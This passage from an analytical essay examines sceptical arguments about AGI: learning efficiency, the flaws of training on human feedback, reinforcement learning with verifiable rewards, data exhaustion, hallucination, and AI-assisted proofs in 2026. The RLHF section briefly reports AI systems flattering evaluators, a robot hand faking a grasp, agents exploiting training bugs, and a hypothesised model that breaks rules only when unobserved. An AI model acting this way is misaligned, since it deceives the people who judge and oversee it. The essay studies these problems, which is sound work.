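Sceptics can accept all of this and still point out that people learn much more than these systems do from far less experience. The Effective Altruism Forum post that put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000 relies heavily on this comparison. Its main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person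 who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have practised for about 23 years. Even on this deliberately generous estimate of human practice, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much experience.

For many skills, nobody could supply that much data. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, because of privacy, and important negotiations happen behind closed doors. The world also changes while a system is learning about it. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few people at its level played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while its own skills stayed fixed. The post argues that preventing forgetting would not solve this, because a system that could learn forever but needed thousands of examples for each lesson would still fall behind in most jobs.

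People also seem to learn more deeply than notes allow. Nobody can play the violin just from reading an excellent description of how to do it, and much professional judgement may be similar. A system that could only add to its notes might remain a beginner, however good those notes were. The July results from the board game support this worry. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice on strategy and tactics, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and stayed far below the expert. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more, but a model can follow detailed steps without understanding the game.

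### The reply from pretraining and shared experience

The figure of 2,500 measures how much experience AlphaStar needed to become good at StarCraft, not how much a broadly trained model needs to learn one more thing. A language model can often follow the rules of a new card game after reading them once, because pretraining has already taught it about cards, turns and winning. Adults also learn new jobs quickly because they already have years of knowledge. The fair comparison is therefore between an adult and a pretrained model that are both learning something unfamiliar.

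The gap looks far smaller on that comparison, at least in games. The leading models had ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, as the human players did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with fewer actions than the median person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But games have fixed rules and give clear results within hours. A new manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was sound, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

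Copies of a model can also share what they learn faster than people can. Suppose a system needs ten times as much experience as a person to learn what that person learns in a year. A thousand copies working in parallel could collect those ten years of experience in under four days. If the system needed 2,500 times as much, the copies would take two and a half years. Whether sharing makes up for the disadvantage therefore depends on how much extra experience the system needs. Sharing also helps only when lessons carry over from one case to another. It cannot supply more experience of one particular patient, or of a company with only one chief executive.

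Retraining offers an answer to the objection about depth. A system could keep notes of new facts for immediate use, then learn the skills behind them when developers next retrain its weights on old and new data. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain does something loosely similar, with one region recording new events quickly and another slowly learning what they have in common. A delay between the two stages would be a serious handicap in some jobs, but it's hard to see why it would rule out general intelligence.

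The necessity premise is therefore false if it means that a system must change its weights to learn. It may still be true in the weaker sense that notes and a long input can never support the kind of expertise people build over years. The available tests cannot settle this because they last only hours or cover only tens of problems.

### Evidence that notes are not enough

A test of the weaker premise would need to last for months. People and AI agents would start the same unfamiliar job with the same instructions, feedback and number of cases. One group of agents would have fixed weights and the best available memory. A second group would also train on the same experience. A third would start afresh every day, to show how much of the others' performance came from learning.

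Sceptics would have strong evidence if the fixed-weight agents stopped improving well below the human level while the agents with updated weights kept improving. The pattern would have to hold across several kinds of work and several generations of models. It would also have to persist after the kind of training Froger and colleagues used, since an agent may fail because nobody has taught it to use its notes. Even then, the result would be evidence only against relying on notes and context alone, and a system could still learn through periodic retraining. If the agents with updated weights stopped improving at the same point, the cause would have to be something other than fixed weights.

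## Do the flaws of training on human feedback limit what AI can do?

An AI system needs some signal of which answers are good, whether it stores what it learns in weights or in notes. For conversation, advice and most writing, developers get that signal from people, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The signal is flawed because people make mistakes, disagree and like to hear that they are right. These flaws clearly make it harder to build AI that does what people want, but whether they also limit what AI can do is a separate question.

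### How RLHF works

RLHF normally follows pretraining and some fine-tuning on example answers. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and from these comparisons the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

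This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, gives a probability of 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of one point and 95% for a lead of three. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to maximise:

average score − λ × KL

As in the experiments on forgetting, the KL divergence measures drift from the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that drift. The reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the model's answers move away from those. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores highly, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

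If training finds the best compromise between score and drift, the new probability of each answer is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/λ), where p₀ is its probability under the starting model. Suppose a model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a precise one 10% of the time, and the precise answer scores two points higher. The precise answer's share rises to 45% with λ = 1 and to 86% with λ = 0.5. This training can greatly change how a model answers, but it does so by multiplying probabilities the model already assigns.

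### Errors, disagreement and flattery

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which a better version of the method could solve, and fundamental ones, which need some other method. Many of these problems come from the people who judge the answers. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. In another, people watched a simulated robotic hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which made it look as if it were grasping the object.

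Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose evaluators always give a conventional answer 1 point. They give an unusual answer 10 points when they recognise its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The unusual answer averages 4 points but loses 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the conventional one higher.

People also want different things. In three well-known projects, pairs of evaluators, or evaluators and researchers, agreed on 63% to 77% of comparisons. Standard training treats the disagreements as random noise, so when preferences really do conflict, the reward model learns the majority's. If evaluators tend to favour answers that match their own opinions, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the language model will learn to flatter. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models flatter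 people to some extent before any RLHF, and that it was unclear how much of the problem RLHF had caused.

Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if it cannot be fully solved within RLHF, which is one training method among several in the current paradigm. They recommend avoiding these problems by using other methods or compensating for them with safety measures. Their claim is much weaker than the persistence premise. Even El Louadi, who is deeply sceptical about superintelligence, rates flattery and today's alignment difficulties as highly tractable.

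### Too much optimisation

Even if people judged perfectly, the reward model would only approximate their judgement, and heavy training against it exploits its errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then trained a language model to score highly on one of the small reward models and tracked its score from the large one.

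The true score rose at first, then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve was approximately:

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the early training helps, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drift d | True reward |
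|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | −0.1 |

The reward peaks at about d = 20, where ln d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero at about d = 55, where ln d = α/β, and after that the model is worse than it was before this training started. The small reward model's score would rise steadily throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model, as a future system might. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons.

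Fresh feedback can postpone the decline. If the developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model after every 5 units of drift, each stage in the example adds 3.0 to the true reward. Four stages then add about 12, compared with 5 for 20 units of drift without retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula but did not test it. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Fresh feedback also does not correct mistakes that the evaluators keep making. The experiment could not include such mistakes, because it defined the true reward as the large reward model's score.

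New comparisons bring diminishing returns, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model of this kind of training:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality among the possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a much larger model in place of people. In their main test, the predicted curve, the square root of a logarithm, accounted for 99% of the variation in the best true reward, though a plain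 logarithm did almost as well. The trend also held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

This severely limits how much a fixed set of comparisons can improve a model. But the formula measures improvement over the starting model and does not limit how good that model can be. The theory treats training as a choice among answers whose quality is already set, so a model with better answers to choose from would start from a higher level. The theory also does not account for choosing new comparisons based on earlier ones.

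### Alignment and ability

Gao's curve shows a model getting worse at satisfying a judge, which is not the same as losing an ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), draws this distinction for unfamiliar situations, where a system may act incompetently or may competently pursue the wrong goal. In a simple simulated world, for example, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers later made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. If it had been better at planning, it might have collected even more of them.

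Ngo and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that developers build AGI by pretraining a large model and then applying RLHF. They point out that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless. A model that understood how people check its work could therefore break the rules only when they were unlikely to notice. Punishing the violations that people catch might only teach it to be subtler. This danger requires a system that is very capable but badly aligned.

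A sceptic who argues from flawed feedback that AGI is unattainable needs one of two further claims. The first is that a system must be aligned to count as AGI. Neither the ten-ability test nor OpenAI's charter requires this. A sceptic could add the requirement, but the argument would then show only that *aligned* AGI is unattainable. An unaligned system could still outperform people at most valuable work.

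Capability and good behaviour do overlap in practice. An adviser who agrees with every plan gives bad advice, and an employer pays for the work a system does, not for what it could have done. If AGI is defined by the work a system does, severe and lasting misbehaviour would count against calling a system AGI. Whether a system qualifies would then depend largely on whether good behaviour taught in one setting carries over to others.

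Recent evidence on this from Anthropic is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

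Kutasov's results weaken the premise that these flaws will persist, since explanations and stories can teach a model things that ratings of its answers do not. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that nobody has yet found a dependable remedy. Both concern how a model behaves and give no reason to think it is incapable of the work.

### Rewards that need no human judge

A sceptic could also claim that ability itself depends on human judgement. If a model could become good only at what people can grade, their mistakes would limit its skill as well as its behaviour. Verifiable rewards avoid this for some tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs software tests gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run, and flattery cannot change its result. Such checks can still be incomplete. Ngo and colleagues cite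 agents that exploited bugs in their training environments, and a program may pass weak tests without being correct.

Another objection is that this training may not give models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving them up to k tries at each problem and counting it as solved if any try succeeded. Allowing many tries reveals abilities that a model has but rarely uses. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem on 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

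The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics.

| Stage of training | Training problems, first try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, first try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly shrank the range of problems it could solve at all. The original model eventually solved 23 of 30 very hard problems. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses do not explain the original model's wider range. Yue and colleagues read its successful attempts at 25 easier problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one correct line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every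 test by luck is nearly impossible. But after 150 training steps, three of the six training algorithms they compared left the model very slightly better than the original on new problems, given 256 tries at each.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) largely supports this account. It examines 29 school-level problems that a small model normally got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 tries. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

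Others think the overall decline hides real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, first-try success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

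When Chen and colleagues instead trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems within 256 tries than the original model did on the harder benchmarks. The model had no correct answers to imitate, but training made its wrong answers less likely, which made all other answers more likely. A refined version of the method matched or beat the original model on all four benchmarks, but the only large gain was on a contest of 30 problems, where it solved three more. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a problem is "unsolvable" for a model, because a model that solves it once in a thousand tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

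Other replies change the measure or the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that verifiable rewards encourage correct reasoning. *KARL* (2026) notes that most studies of this question use tasks with a single reply. It found that reinforcement learning improved the best result at every number of tries for agents that work through a task in many steps, and that these agents solved some problems they had never solved before.

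The disagreement may arise partly because the models have different abilities before reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes whether a model can carry out each step of a solution at that stage from whether it ever combines the steps. Reinforcement learning can make whole solutions common if the model sometimes produces them, but if it never combines the steps, there is no success to reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step learned nothing from reinforcement learning for this reason. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to then bring large gains.

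In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well, often with accuracy above 69%, but usually failed at problems that required combining two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed close to zero in most settings.

In theory, reinforcement learning can never make an answer more likely if its probability is exactly zero, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes, citing earlier analyses. Language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability, so the practical obstacle is that a good answer may be too rare to find. Developers can make it less rare with more pretraining, better ways of exploring or examples. Yue and colleagues themselves found that training on solutions written by a stronger model widened the range of problems a smaller one could solve.

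Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the training they examined, their result does not place a limit below human level. They found that the trained model can solve roughly what the original could solve with many tries, and a sceptic would still have to show that this is too little to reach human level. They restrict their conclusion to current training methods and recommend agents that interact with an environment over many steps. Making a rare success reliable also helps anyone who cannot check 256 answers. Where a computer can check them, AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

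### Work that no program can check

Most jobs, unlike mathematics contests, require judgements that no program can check, such as whether a strategy is wise, a diagnosis was explained kindly or a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They do not argue that AGI is impossible. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

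The gap shows up, for example, in judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of experts on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Three months later, Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable publicly available models, scored below it.

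With only 92 pairs, these numbers are imprecise. Coin tosses would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, so the fall from 60% to chance may be partly luck. The test also measures agreement with experts, who sometimes disagree with one another, rather than which proposals would have led to useful results. Still, there is no sign that this kind of judgement is improving along with skill in mathematics and programming. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, that is better evidence of a missing ability than any of the flaws in RLHF.

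Flawed human feedback could limit what an AI system can do, but not necessarily to the level of one careless evaluator. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, which is one of the original attractions of RLHF. Pooling judgments also helps when evaluators make mistakes independently. If each of nine evaluators is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Pooling fails when they all make the same mistake, for example because an answer sounds confident. Casper and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for superhuman systems, whose errors people may be unable to spot.

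The problem is therefore more serious for superintelligence than for AGI. A well-educated adult also learns judgement from teachers, colleagues and customers who contradict one another and sometimes prefer flattery. This feedback still produces competent adults, so its flaws alone cannot explain why a machine would fall short of that level. A sceptic could reply that people learn much more from each correction, but then the obstacle would be slow learning rather than flawed feedback.

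Many open-ended tasks also have results that can be checked later. A company can carry out a research proposal, and a forecast eventually proves right or wrong. Rewards based on these results do not depend on whether an evaluator liked the answer. They are slow, expensive and partly a matter of luck, which may explain why progress on these tasks lags behind. No later result will settle other questions, such as whether a poem is moving or a compromise is fair. Human judgement is the standard for these questions as well as the source of feedback, and AGI would only have to meet that standard about as well as an educated person does.

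## Are models confined to what people already know?

People wrote most of the text a model learns from, and some sceptics conclude that it can never know more than its human sources. This objection combines four independent claims: that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date, that human text is running out, that models cannot avoid making false statements, and that they can only recombine what is in their data.

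### Knowledge that stops at a date

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. If the cutoff is in March, the weights cannot contain the result of an election held the following November. They also cannot contain the information in a company's private files.

Retrieval gets round both problems. Software divides a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the user's question, finds the passages with the closest lists and puts them in the model's input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis and colleagues calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x as:

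p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

The sum covers the retrieved passages z. The first factor measures how relevant a passage seems, and the second is the probability that the model outputs the answer y given that passage.

Lewis and colleagues tested this on 82 political offices that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. When they swapped in a 2018 copy without changing the weights, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders.

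Current systems can also search the web, query databases and run programs, so they can obtain results that nobody has written down. They may still miss the right page or rely on an inaccurate one. But they can catch up on what happened after their knowledge cutoff by reading, as a scientist does after a winter in Antarctica. Whether they can turn what they read into lasting skill is a separate question about learning after deployment.

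### The supply of human text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how much text is left. They put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the value of repeating data. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If training datasets grew 2.5-fold each year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over two years.

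Running out of new text would force developers to find other ways of improving models, but it would not erase what models have already learned. The obvious substitute is text generated by models, but training on it can badly degrade them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

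The main cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each generation of models learns from 2,000 documents written by the one before. The chance that none of the 2,000 mentions the fact is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Later generations cannot recover a lost fact, so the number of rare facts that have disappeared grows over many generations.

This experiment discarded the human text after the first generation, which no developer has a reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed what happens when developers keep everything and add the generated data to it. For a simple linear model whose error is c after one generation, the error after n generations is:

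- replacing the old data each time: c × n
- keeping all the data: at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the error is 100c in the first case. In the second, it is at most 1.63c, and it stays below 1.65c however long the process continues. The same contrast appeared in experiments with small language models.

Even if a model avoids collapse, it learns nothing new about the world by training on its own unfiltered text. New information has to come from outside the model, such as from a proof checker that rejects bad attempts or from the results of the model's actions. If a model proves a theorem on one try in 100 and developers keep only the proofs that pass the check, the new training data contain correct proofs that no person wrote. Genewein and colleagues think that training on such self-generated data, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage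 of text "relatively smoothly". They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

### Are false statements unavoidable?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that no language model can avoid this entirely. They number all the possible models and questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, since it is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

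The proof is sound, but its assumptions are far from ordinary use. It defines the "truth" specifically so that the models get it wrong, and it counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It also applies to every computer program, and to people if a computer could in principle reproduce what their brains do. Even infinitely many errors may be too rare to matter. A model that was right about every question shorter than a million words, and wrong about all longer ones, would satisfy the theorem without misleading anybody. Suzuki and colleagues proved in 2025 that good enough data and training can make the probability of hallucination negligible.

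Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a more practical result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared generating a true answer with the easier task of telling true answers from false ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid answers and random errors, and let e be the share that the model, used as a classifier, puts in the wrong group. Then, for a model fresh from pretraining:

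rate of false answers ≥ 2e − (valid answers per question)/(possible errors per question) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday, it cannot distinguish the right date from a wrong one, so e is 50%. There is one valid answer and 364 possible errors. If δ is zero, the formula implies that the model will answer falsely at least 99.7% of the time, which matches blind guessing.

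The same reasoning gives a rule for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is unavoidable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They blame its persistence partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so that guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so a guess that is right with probability p earns 10p − 9 points on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above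 0.9.

Models can already decline to answer. When OpenAI presented the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of factual questions without web search:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model scored slightly lower on this measure of knowledge but made only about a third as many errors. Declining to answer adds no knowledge, and a 26% error rate is still high. But a definition of AGI based on an educated adult cannot require a system never to be wrong.

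### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The claim that models can only recombine their data would be much more damaging if it meant that they can never discover anything. In November 2026, it met a severe test. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates that count by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error at this size is below about 1.1 million, and it implies a similar limit for every larger number.

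On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He had been learning the relevant mathematics since he was a student, hoping to attempt the problem decades later. He steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and identified the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then moved far ahead of him.

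Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the argument builds on Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method counts points by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 points. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart over the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need roughly a thousand lifts.

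A version of the proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only the code, about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check that compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker also accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

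So far, people have verified the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it, and Maier noted three days after the release that nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving them.

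Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof is weak evidence that Claude could have proved the hypothesis alone. His part matters less for the claim about recombination, because the decisive idea came from Claude and no human source contained the proof. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been writing a 940-page proof of his own. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Masullo's proof takes a different approach, and he says it is far from ready.

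### Other discoveries of 2026

The matrix multiplication result is in one respect even stronger evidence, because it contradicted what many experts expected, and a model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would not have found it wrong. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many thought the best possible value was 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier describes how OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, then a proof in November that no method can do better. With that exponent, doubling the size of very large tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method.

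In July, an AI model also resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. In 2026, 95 of the top 300 were resolved, only seven of them by people working without AI, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

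According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may need more searching than insight. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a large set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, of which 21% were counterexamples. It classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three of the others within days.

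The October results also help separate the model's contribution from that of its users. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* comparison of Alpöge's long, expert-guided work with these results, most of which came from a single prompt. However, the model produced no published result on more than 90% of the problems.

### Is a discovery only a recombination?

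A sceptic can reply, with good evidence, that these proofs are still recombinations. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative", and noted that human mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

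If recombination means arranging old elements in a new way, then every proof is a recombination, since it derives its conclusion from axioms and earlier theorems. A sequence of ten steps, each chosen from 1,000 known techniques, can take 10³⁰ forms, and the hard part is finding one that works. In this sense, the claim that models only recombine is true but sets no useful limit. If the claim means that a model cannot go beyond what people have already worked out, the discoveries of 2026 refute it.

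A claim between these two is that models cannot invent a fundamentally new concept or theory, and the discoveries do not refute it. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and adds that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will carry over to other areas. People also posed most of the problems that were solved. Choosing a fruitful question is a different skill, and the comparisons of research proposals gave little sign that models have it. But most well-educated adults never invent a theory either, so the ability matters more for superintelligence than for AGI.

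### Outside mathematics

Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because proofs, unlike new drugs, school reforms or company strategies, offer verifiable rewards. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

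These views are compatible because a faster training method is easier to test than a wedding plan. Neither view settles how much valuable work can be tested with a reasonable amount of time and money. Even in mathematics, practical benefits may come slowly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected people who understood the ideas to find some eventually.

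The successes therefore refute the claim that a model trained on human text can produce nothing new, since one clear counterexample is enough. They do not show that models can make discoveries in chemistry or economics, where the evidence for an idea often doesn't exist until somebody collects it.

### Knowledge that comes from acting in the world

Text contains what people noticed and thought worth writing down. It describes the feel of a stripped screw badly, if at all, and it may not describe a chemical reaction that no one has run yet. The strongest remaining argument that models are confined to what people already know is therefore that a system can learn about the physical world only by observing it and acting in it.

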